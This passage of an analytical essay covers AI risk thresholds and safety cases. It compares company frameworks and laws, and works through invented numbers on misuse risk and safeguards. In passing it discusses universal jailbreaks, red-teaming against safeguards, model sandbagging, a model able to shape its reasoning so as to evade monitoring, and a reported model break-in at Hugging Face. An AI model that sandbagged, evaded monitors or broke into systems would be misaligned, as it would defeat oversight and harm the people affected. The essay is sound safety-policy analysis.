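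Before releasing a model it rates High, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified what they should be. The safeguards get stricter as the danger increases, but OpenAI sets no maximum frequency for the harm. The DO-178 standard for aircraft software doesn't set one either, but the FAA still limits how often the failure condition as a whole may occur.

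In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing the framework. Its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical, still using the 2025 definition. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety cases it wants for training.

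OpenAI sets a much lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law. The framework's worst class starts at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, uses the same figures but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers four kinds of "systemic" risk: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The code has no threshold in deaths or money, and signatories set their own criteria for accepting a risk. OpenAI requires residual risk to stay within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. It estimates severity and probability for each of the four kinds except manipulation, but gives no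 number for the acceptable level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the highest bar of all for what counts as catastrophic, but gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that, for example, small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with a model's help. The policy comes closest to a death toll in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

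Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It does not quantify the harm or the risk.

| Text | Worst class of harm | Test for accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
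| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, no figure | Company explains why benefits justify the risk |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm, no figure | Company judges the safeguards adequate for each capability level |
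| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion, in one incident | Left to the developer |
| EU, Code of Practice | Four kinds of systemic risk, no figure | Left to the developer |

These definitions set very different thresholds. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed enough people to exceed California's threshold, but would have needed to be more than ten times deadlier to exceed OpenAI's. The Fukushima disaster led to over $110 billion in compensation and clean-up costs and no early radiation deaths. If an AI model caused a similar disaster, the loss would be more than 100 times California's dollar threshold but still below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

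The amount of financial damage treated as equivalent to one death also varies. California's two figures work out at $20 million per death. OpenAI's work out at $100 million, if "thousands" is read as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. Relative to a deadly pandemic, a cyberattack that does great financial damage but kills few people is therefore less likely to count as severe under OpenAI's framework than under California's law.

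### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company might promise, for instance, that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A capability threshold is an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, that a model may not have unless the company adds safeguards. All four company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, using capability as a proxy for risk.

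A model's abilities are an imperfect stand-in for risk, because harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, how often safeguards stop them and how well the victims can defend themselves. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, show how a company could connect abilities to risk. It would first set a "risk tolerance", then measure the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. Any two of these determine the third.

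Suppose that ten groups a year try to use a model for an attack, that the model adds 1 in 1,000 to each group's chance of success, and that a share s of the groups get past the safeguards. (All the figures are invented.) The added risk per year is then about

10 × 0.001 × s = 0.01 × s

If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards can let through at most 1% of the groups. A later model that adds 1 in 100 to each group's chance needs safeguards that let through at most 0.1%. If the developer can't build them, it has to limit the model's abilities or admit that it is exceeding its tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether letting through 1% was too much.

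The main argument for a numerical limit, made by Campos and colleagues, is that without one, risk can creep upwards with each new model while safeguards fall behind. A number also lets outsiders compare the risk from AI with the risk from aircraft or chemical plants, and it is harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. A company that chooses its criteria after seeing the test results can pick ones that those results meet.

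Existing capability thresholds can be vague too. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern about biological weapons but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance because the developer attaches no number to "severe public safety risks". The numbers companies do use mostly measure capability. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is by speeding up AI progress fivefold for several months, and Anthropic has a threshold at double the normal pace. Neither threshold includes an estimate of how likely a disaster becomes once a model reaches it.

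The case against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes this point in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that risk thresholds provide the most direct link to effects on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators could draw on decades of crash records, but a general-purpose model has many uses and no record of disasters. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it writes working exploits, but can only guess how many criminals will want to use them.

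A strict limit may also encourage bad estimates. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares safety limits across fields, calls this danger "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". The collider bounds and the Reactor Safety Study show that careful people can produce very small numbers that rest on a few untested assumptions.

Capability thresholds are easier to measure, but measuring them can still go wrong. Constantin relays an account from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that relies on a capability threshold therefore has to notice when a model has crossed it. OpenAI allows for some of this error by treating its test results as a lower bound on ability and assuming that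 a model has crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out.

A sensible compromise is to use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and to use capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. The answers would be rough, but outsiders could challenge them more easily than they can challenge what OpenAI calls its "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

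### The probabilities that exist

Few figures for acceptable yearly risk have been published, and the two examples here differ by a factor of a million. Campos and colleagues give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Buhl and colleagues, in the safety case sketch described earlier, use one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

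Both figures are examples of what a limit could look like, and neither is based on evidence about what people will tolerate. The outcomes are hardly comparable, because an attack on infrastructure may kill nobody. But 10% is a strange example, because an attack that killed 50 people once every ten years would be 500 times as frequent as HSE allows for an accident that deadly at a hazardous industrial site. Campos and colleagues themselves want companies to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

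*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors eventually setting the tolerance as a combination of probability and measured severity, but accepts a probability attached to a described scenario until that is practical. It also suggests using subjective probabilities where experts disagree on likelihoods. It cites medical devices, for which the US Food and Drug Administration considers the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. An AI developer could copy this structure, though the chance that a malfunction causes harm would be much harder to estimate when the harm depends on what a criminal does with the model.

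A graded scale, with one limit for a thousand deaths and a stricter one for a million, would also need severity classes. MIT FutureTech has published a set for AI. The top class covers more than a million deaths or an existential threat to humanity, and the class below includes up to a million deaths. These classes could be used for step 1 of the severity-rarity argument, but they do not include the tolerable frequencies needed for step 2.

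### A nuclear-style limit, as an illustration

ONR's upper level for a nuclear site is one accident with 100 or more deaths in 100,000 years. ONR does not tighten this level for larger death tolls, and nobody in the sources above proposes it for AI. The table extends it purely as an illustration, using

F(N) = 10^-5 × (100/N)^α

F(N) is the permitted yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. α sets how steeply this limit falls as N rises, and the Dutch limit for hazardous plants uses α = 2. In the table, "thousands" means 2,000 deaths, and the COVID-19 toll is roughly 20 million.

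| Point on the severity scale | Deaths | Limit per year, α = 1 | Limit per year, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's line | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Sketch by Buhl and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Top class on MIT FutureTech's scale | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| A COVID-like weapon, as in Anthropic's threshold | 20 million | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 4,000 trillion |
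| Human extinction | 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 640 million trillion |

ONR's lower level would make every figure 100 times stricter. The one-in-ten-million figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch equals the α = 2 limit for 1,000 deaths, so it is not extreme by nuclear standards.

The choice of α hardly affects the limit at 50 deaths, but by the last row it changes the limit by a factor of 80 million. A regulator who borrowed a limit from another industry would therefore have to decide how much worse one huge disaster is than many small ones. Nuclear limits can't settle this, because they were meant for accidents that leave most of society intact.

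The limits in the lower rows are also too low for any argument to establish that they are met. In the invented collider example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed added a risk of 1 in 10 million. That would meet the α = 1 limit for OpenAI's severe harm, but it is 100 times the limit for a million deaths. Safety arguments about AI are newer and less tested than those about colliders, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is an optimistic estimate for them.

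For the largest disasters, then, a limit of this kind amounts to a ban unless the developer can show that the model cannot cause them. Some people would prefer an explicit ban. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of AI "red lines" to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any probability. A red line avoids the need for tiny probability limits, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a model hasn't crossed it.

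ONR's limit applies to one site, while an AI limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If each ran an independent 1 in a million risk per year of killing 1,000 people, their combined risk would be about 1 in 62,500 per year.

### Who may accept the risk

In most safety-critical industries, the company that profits from a risk does not set the limit on it. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from the European think tank CFG, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. AI developers mostly set their own limits. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and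 a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide.

The objection is that developers accept a risk on behalf of others. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model, but most people whom a pandemic or large cyberattack would hurt have no stake in the company and never agreed to the risk. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through "democratically legitimate processes". Until then, they want developers to publish an explicit figure and consult the public about it, because a company that publishes no figure still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses.

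Anthropic largely agrees with critics that outsiders should judge, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. They disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

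In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to meet a safety standard regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Under a similar clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI admits it publicly and that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

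Competition is a real problem, but comparing each company's risk with its rivals' can hide most of the danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 0.1% with no dangerous models available, 2% with one and 2.1% with two. If two companies each offer such a model, either can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Withdrawing both would lower it by 2 points, ten times the sum of those two separate reductions.

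*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments failed to set safety goals for AI, and that the technology's promoters instead applied the logic of an arms race, which speeds up adoption and reduces safety. On this view, letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable helped cause the race, so the race can't justify letting them decide.

Anthropic has accepted some constraints on this kind of reasoning. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it says it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that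 catastrophic risk is contained. These promises make the reasoning easier to inspect, but the company still judges whether it is ahead and whether its argument is strong.

Developers can also reply that the public shares in the benefits, such as new medicines, and Anthropic has promised to explain why those benefits justify the risks. British nuclear regulation also weighs costs against risks, but normally only below a risk limit that the operator did not choose. Anthropic's comparison has no such limit, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify any risk. The LessWrong post argues that people should be much more cautious when everyone's lives are at stake and there is no second chance, particularly as humanity faces no other threat that only superintelligence could avert.

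Public authorities would not necessarily choose a good limit. Britain and the Netherlands set very different limits for hazardous plants, though both governments had long experience of such plants. An AI regulator would start with even less data, so its first limit would probably be crude and should be revised. But companies lack the same data and have more to gain from a lax limit, so this is not a reason to leave the choice to them.

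Governments could also start gathering estimates before they set a limit. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, which would produce loss estimates from people outside the AI companies. The exercise should work best for losses around California's $1 billion threshold, since no insurer could pay out on the last row of the table.

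## AI misuse: safety cases where a person has to carry out the harm

If a chatbot only answers requests, someone who wants to release a germ or break into a power station has to get the model's help and then carry out the attack themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines two safety cases for this situation. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help an attacker much. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities. A model that chooses its own actions can start harm without an attacker, so it needs other arguments.

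### Arguing that the model is not capable enough

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, with its red lines and its limit of one in ten million per year, was an early inability argument. A month later Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a more detailed one for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Their argument descends from a broad claim to test scores:

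1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, through either conventional or new kinds of attack.
2. A short list of "risk models" covers the conventional attacks. Each names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The model does not raise any of these attackers to the level of the next tier. For the non-expert, the next tier is a "cybersecurity apprentice".
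4. On tasks that stand in for the real attack, the non-expert with the model, or the model working alone, performs worse than an apprentice.
5. The testers got the model to show everything it can do.

The stand-in tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A computer can mark them by checking whether the player found the string.

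A developer doesn't need to test every imaginable attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ones, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Tests of modest attacks are then evidence about the worst ones, but only if models learn to do tasks in roughly the order of how hard people find them.

Nobody can test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case, and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that this could fail because the harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, or because the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. Withdrawal is also impossible in practice once a developer has published the model for anyone to download.

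The template contains no probabilities. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because connecting test scores to a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign it a probability. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95^10). As with the colliders, a false claim would remove the reason for thinking the model safe, though it would not by itself make the model dangerous.

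### Why the argument weakens as models improve

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. The tests may not represent real attacks, or the experts may have put the threshold in the wrong place, though both errors matter little when a model is far below the threshold.

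As an invented example, suppose an apprentice scores 50% on the tasks, and test scores measure real-world usefulness with a standard error of 10 points. For a model that scores 20% to be as useful as an apprentice, the test would have to understate its usefulness by at least three standard errors, which has a chance of about 1 in 740. For a model that scores 40%, an error of at least one standard error is enough, which has a chance of about 1 in 6. The developer can truthfully report that both models are below the threshold.

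Several of the likely errors make a model look safer than it is. Testers may put too little effort into drawing out its abilities, while an attacker adds better tools or trains it further. A government's hackers may have a private collection of software flaws to train it on. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to absorb some of these errors, but the next model will cross a more conservative threshold sooner.

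The template also measures only whether a model makes attackers more skilled. A model that let each criminal attack a hundred times as many targets, without improving their skills, could pass even though the harm might grow a hundredfold. Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for future research.

### Where the leading models stand

By late 2026, the leading developers could no longer use the inability argument for some of the most serious dangers. OpenAI gave it up for biology in 2025, when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

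OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, then rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An inability argument like the one in the 2024 template could not succeed for such a model.

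Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. Anthropic had reached the same findings for Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July.

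Anthropic's safety case therefore still relies on its models' inability to help with novel weapons, which could be the deadliest, and on safeguards for known weapons. But Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and MCNAIR, in an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, stresses how much the CB-2 finding depends on evaluations that people have to run. These are slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. The system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, but it also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

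Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The model therefore needs two safety cases, one that depends on how well Fable's safeguards work and another that depends more on how well Anthropic checks Mythos customers.

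### Arguing from safeguards

The most detailed published argument of this type comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer's top claim is that the safeguarded model does not increase expected harm, for example in deaths per year, by more than a threshold T. Three claims support it:

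- The model could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- With the safeguards and the developer's procedures in place, the risk along that path stays below T.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

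The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters both requests and answers. It checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours. Each measure adds to the time an attacker needs, and the argument is that most attackers will give up before they succeed, so none of the measures has to be unbreakable.

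To measure the time, the developer hires a "red team" to try to get the model to answer harmful requests. Experts write the requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each tester gets answered after a given number of hours. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban, based on how long a second team takes to get around the identity checks.

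The developer tries to err on the side of caution. It hires testers who are better at evading safeguards than novices, pays them well for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers may also work through the requests in any order, while a real attacker needs the answers in a useful sequence.

### A full calculation

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the tools that person already has. Clymer and colleagues turn it into expected harm with the formula

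R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates R without the model and with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

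Safeguards enter the formula only as lost time. Suppose a user of the unrestricted model makes Q useful requests a week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) weeks, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where "pre" means before safeguards and "post" means after. The user makes the same progress but later.

Clymer and colleagues give no values for attempts, success or damage in the paper itself, but refer readers to a companion website for their simulation's example settings. The inputs below are not those settings, and all except the two-week minimum are invented. In this example, there are 10 attempts a year, each of which would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. An unrestricted user makes one useful request a day, and the safeguards add three days to each request, so a day's progress takes four days.

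| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unrestricted model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 80% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 24 weeks | 15% | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 96 weeks | 5% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| **Average over all attempts** | | 0.01% | 0.48% | 0.065% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 1 | 48 | 6.5 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Someone who works against the safeguards for 96 weeks gets as far as an unrestricted user gets in 24 weeks, so they have a 1% chance. Someone who gives up after six weeks gets as far as an unrestricted user gets in a week and a half, which is below the two-week minimum, so they fail. Weighting the chances by the shares gives 0.15 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.065%, and 10 × 0.00065 × 1,000 = 6.5 deaths a year.

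The safeguarded model therefore adds 6.5 - 1 = 5.5 expected deaths a year, compared with 47 for the unrestricted one. The safeguards remove 88% of the added harm, but successful attacks are still 6.5 times as frequent as they would be without the model, rising from once in 1,000 years to about once in 154. The added frequency is about 1 in 180 per year, which is 55,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an event that kills 1,000 people.

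The formula gives a wrong result when safeguards are stronger. If they slowed users down by a factor of 16 instead of 4, the most persistent attackers would have a 0.1% chance of success with the model, compared with 0.2% without it. By the formula, the model would then save half a life a year. In reality, attackers would work without the model, or use it only for the few steps they could not manage alone. Clymer and colleagues assume that users make the same requests in the same order whatever the safeguards. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Here, that would mean at least treating negative uplift as zero.

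### How uncertain the result is

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. Other researchers have started to estimate such parameters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each split into steps. For each model, the researchers estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. They use a panel of human experts, and language models playing experts, to link these estimates to an AI model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks. They find that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and extends them to more targets, for reasons that vary between the cyberattack models.

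This improves on a bare test score because a developer can see which factor drives the result. But the link from hacking tasks to real attacks depends on expert judgement, and simulated experts may repeat mistakes in the human writing they were trained on. The researchers give an uncertainty for each estimate, and these uncertainties grow when the factors are multiplied.

In the invented example, the added harm is the product of three inputs: 10 attempts, an added success chance of 0.00055, and 1,000 deaths. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 5 of its central estimate, and the errors are independent and lognormal, then the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 5^√3, or about 16, of its own central estimate. The 90% range around the estimate of 5.5 deaths a year is therefore 0.3 to 89.

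As in the Reactor Safety Study, wide error bounds raise the average, here to about 23 deaths a year, about four times the central estimate of 5.5. A developer whose criterion is expected harm should therefore compare T with 23. If T were 10 deaths a year, the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the average.

### When one method works for everyone

The formula treats attempts as independent, but attackers can share what they learn. A "universal jailbreak" is a method that gets the model to answer any harmful request as if it had no safeguards. Once someone posts one online, every attacker can use it, which makes it a common-cause failure, like a fire that disables both of an aircraft's computers. The person who finds it doesn't have to intend harm, and far more people look for one after a model is released than before.

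Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and fix any problem, or restrict access, within a month. In a simulation with example inputs, the risk does not cross T until three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need time to finish their attempts. Responding within a month is fast enough in that case, but would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

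To see what a shared method does to the worst outcomes, suppose the invented model has a 5% chance each year that a universal jailbreak circulates unnoticed all year. Expected deaths rise from 6.5 to

0.95 × 6.5 + 0.05 × 48 = 8.6 a year

This is an increase of about a third. The chance of two or more successful attacks in the same year rises much more, from about 1 in 48,000 to about 1 in 13,000. A developer who looks only at the average would miss most of the change. Anthropic reports in its system card that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is encouraging, but it cannot show how long the next one would go unnoticed.

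The approach works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause great harm. That is a serious limitation for cybersecurity in 2026. One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target "given only a high level desired goal". An attacker with such a model may need to get past the safeguards only once, so adding three days to each request would hardly matter.

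Defences outside the model continue to help after a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an alternative. In the formula, such measures lower D or the chance of success. If better medical preparation halved the deaths from each successful attack, expected deaths would halve in every column of the table, including the one for the unrestricted model.

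### Whether worse misuse is rarer

Clymer and colleagues use a single average, D, for the damage from a successful attempt. A developer making the severity-rarity argument would have to repeat the calculation for each class of severity and show that frequency falls fast enough as severity rises. Frequency should fall, because fewer people want to kill thousands than want to steal or to hurt one enemy, and because a larger attack usually requires more steps, any of which can fail. Hanson's slope of 1.4 for deaths from terrorist attacks is consistent with this, since a slope above 1 means that larger attacks contribute less to expected deaths.

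A simple model shows how an AI assistant could change that. Let the number of willing attackers fall to 40% with each tenfold rise in deaths. Let each tenfold rise also require one more difficult step, which attackers complete 10% of the time. Frequency is then multiplied by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 from one band to the next, and a = -log10(0.04) = 1.4. (Both inputs are invented to match Hanson's figure.) Now let the assistant improve the odds at each step while people's intentions stay the same:

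| Chance of completing each extra step | Slope a | Expected deaths, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.4 times |
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.8 times |
| 25% | 1.0 | equal |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2 times |

Above 25%, the largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, although they are rarer than small ones. An assistant that tripled the chance at every step would multiply the ratio of attacks four bands up to the smallest attacks by 3^4 = 81. The earliest and most numerous records would be of small attacks, and they would give little warning of this increase.

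The result depends on which steps the model helps with. If it triples the chance of success at only every second step, because the others require hands-on skill or scarce materials, the slope is about 1.16 and larger attacks still contribute less than smaller ones. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is therefore especially important, because it concerns the scarcity of expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in making novel weapons. A model that crossed it would remove one of the main obstacles that now keep the worst attacks rare.

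Safeguards that are strictest for the worst harms can make those harms even rarer relative to milder ones, because they slow the most dangerous projects most. Anthropic's safeguards work this way to some extent. Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity to keep a safety margin, yet lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. The effect lasts only if the safeguards hold, and a universal jailbreak would undo it for all classes of harm at once.

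In cybersecurity, the "more steps" argument is weaker from the start. An attacker who has found a flaw in widely used software may be able to attack a thousand organisations with little more work than attacking one. The number of victims then depends mainly on how many organisations use the software and how quickly they repair it. The extended reach that the nine cyber models predict is therefore a bigger problem for the severity-rarity argument than a similar gain in speed would be, because it turns small attacks into large ones.

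The simple model also assumes that people who want to do great harm are no more capable than anyone else. Clymer and colleagues' safety case considers novices, but more capable people also use AI for dangerous work. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. These users may not have planned to kill anyone, and Anthropic can count only the users it catches. Still, such groups have expertise, money and time, so a three-day delay per request would deter them much less than it would deter novices. A safety case that covers only novices is therefore incomplete unless the developer can show separately that the model adds little to what these groups can already do.

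There have been too few very large attacks to establish how steep the slope is. If an analyst fits a power law to ten large attacks and gets a slope of 1.4, the standard error is about 1.4/√10 = 0.44, and the 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 2.3. At a slope of 0.5, each band adds three times the expected deaths of the band below it, while at 2.3 it adds only a twentieth. Halving the standard error would take 40 large attacks, and data from before capable AI models would still not show what happens once attackers can use those models.

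## Driverless cars: autonomy within a limited operating area

Very large attacks are rare, but driverless cars crash often enough for researchers to count the results. Their record of harm is the most detailed of any autonomous system. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

### Where the safety claim applies

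Waymo's cars do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain: the places, types of road, speeds and weather for which the developer claims the car is safe. If conditions change too much, for instance because of thick fog, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, often by pulling over.

Limiting a driverless car's operating conditions keeps the list of dangers short enough to test. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers can hardly foresee every relevant situation if they don't know where a machine will operate. They give the example of mobile robots in an open work yard, which may not properly avoid a type of moving object that the engineers overlooked.

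The limits also affect how severe a single crash can be. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph carries 4.7 times as much energy as the same car at 30 mph. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence about freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles so far, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

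A limited operating area does less to prevent multiple crashes from the same cause, because the cars in a fleet share software. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. Still, a car company can list the streets its cars will use, whereas many AI agents have no fixed operating area.

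### A separate limit for each severity

The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Before deploying the cars, Waymo breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence. It later uses crash statistics to check that process.

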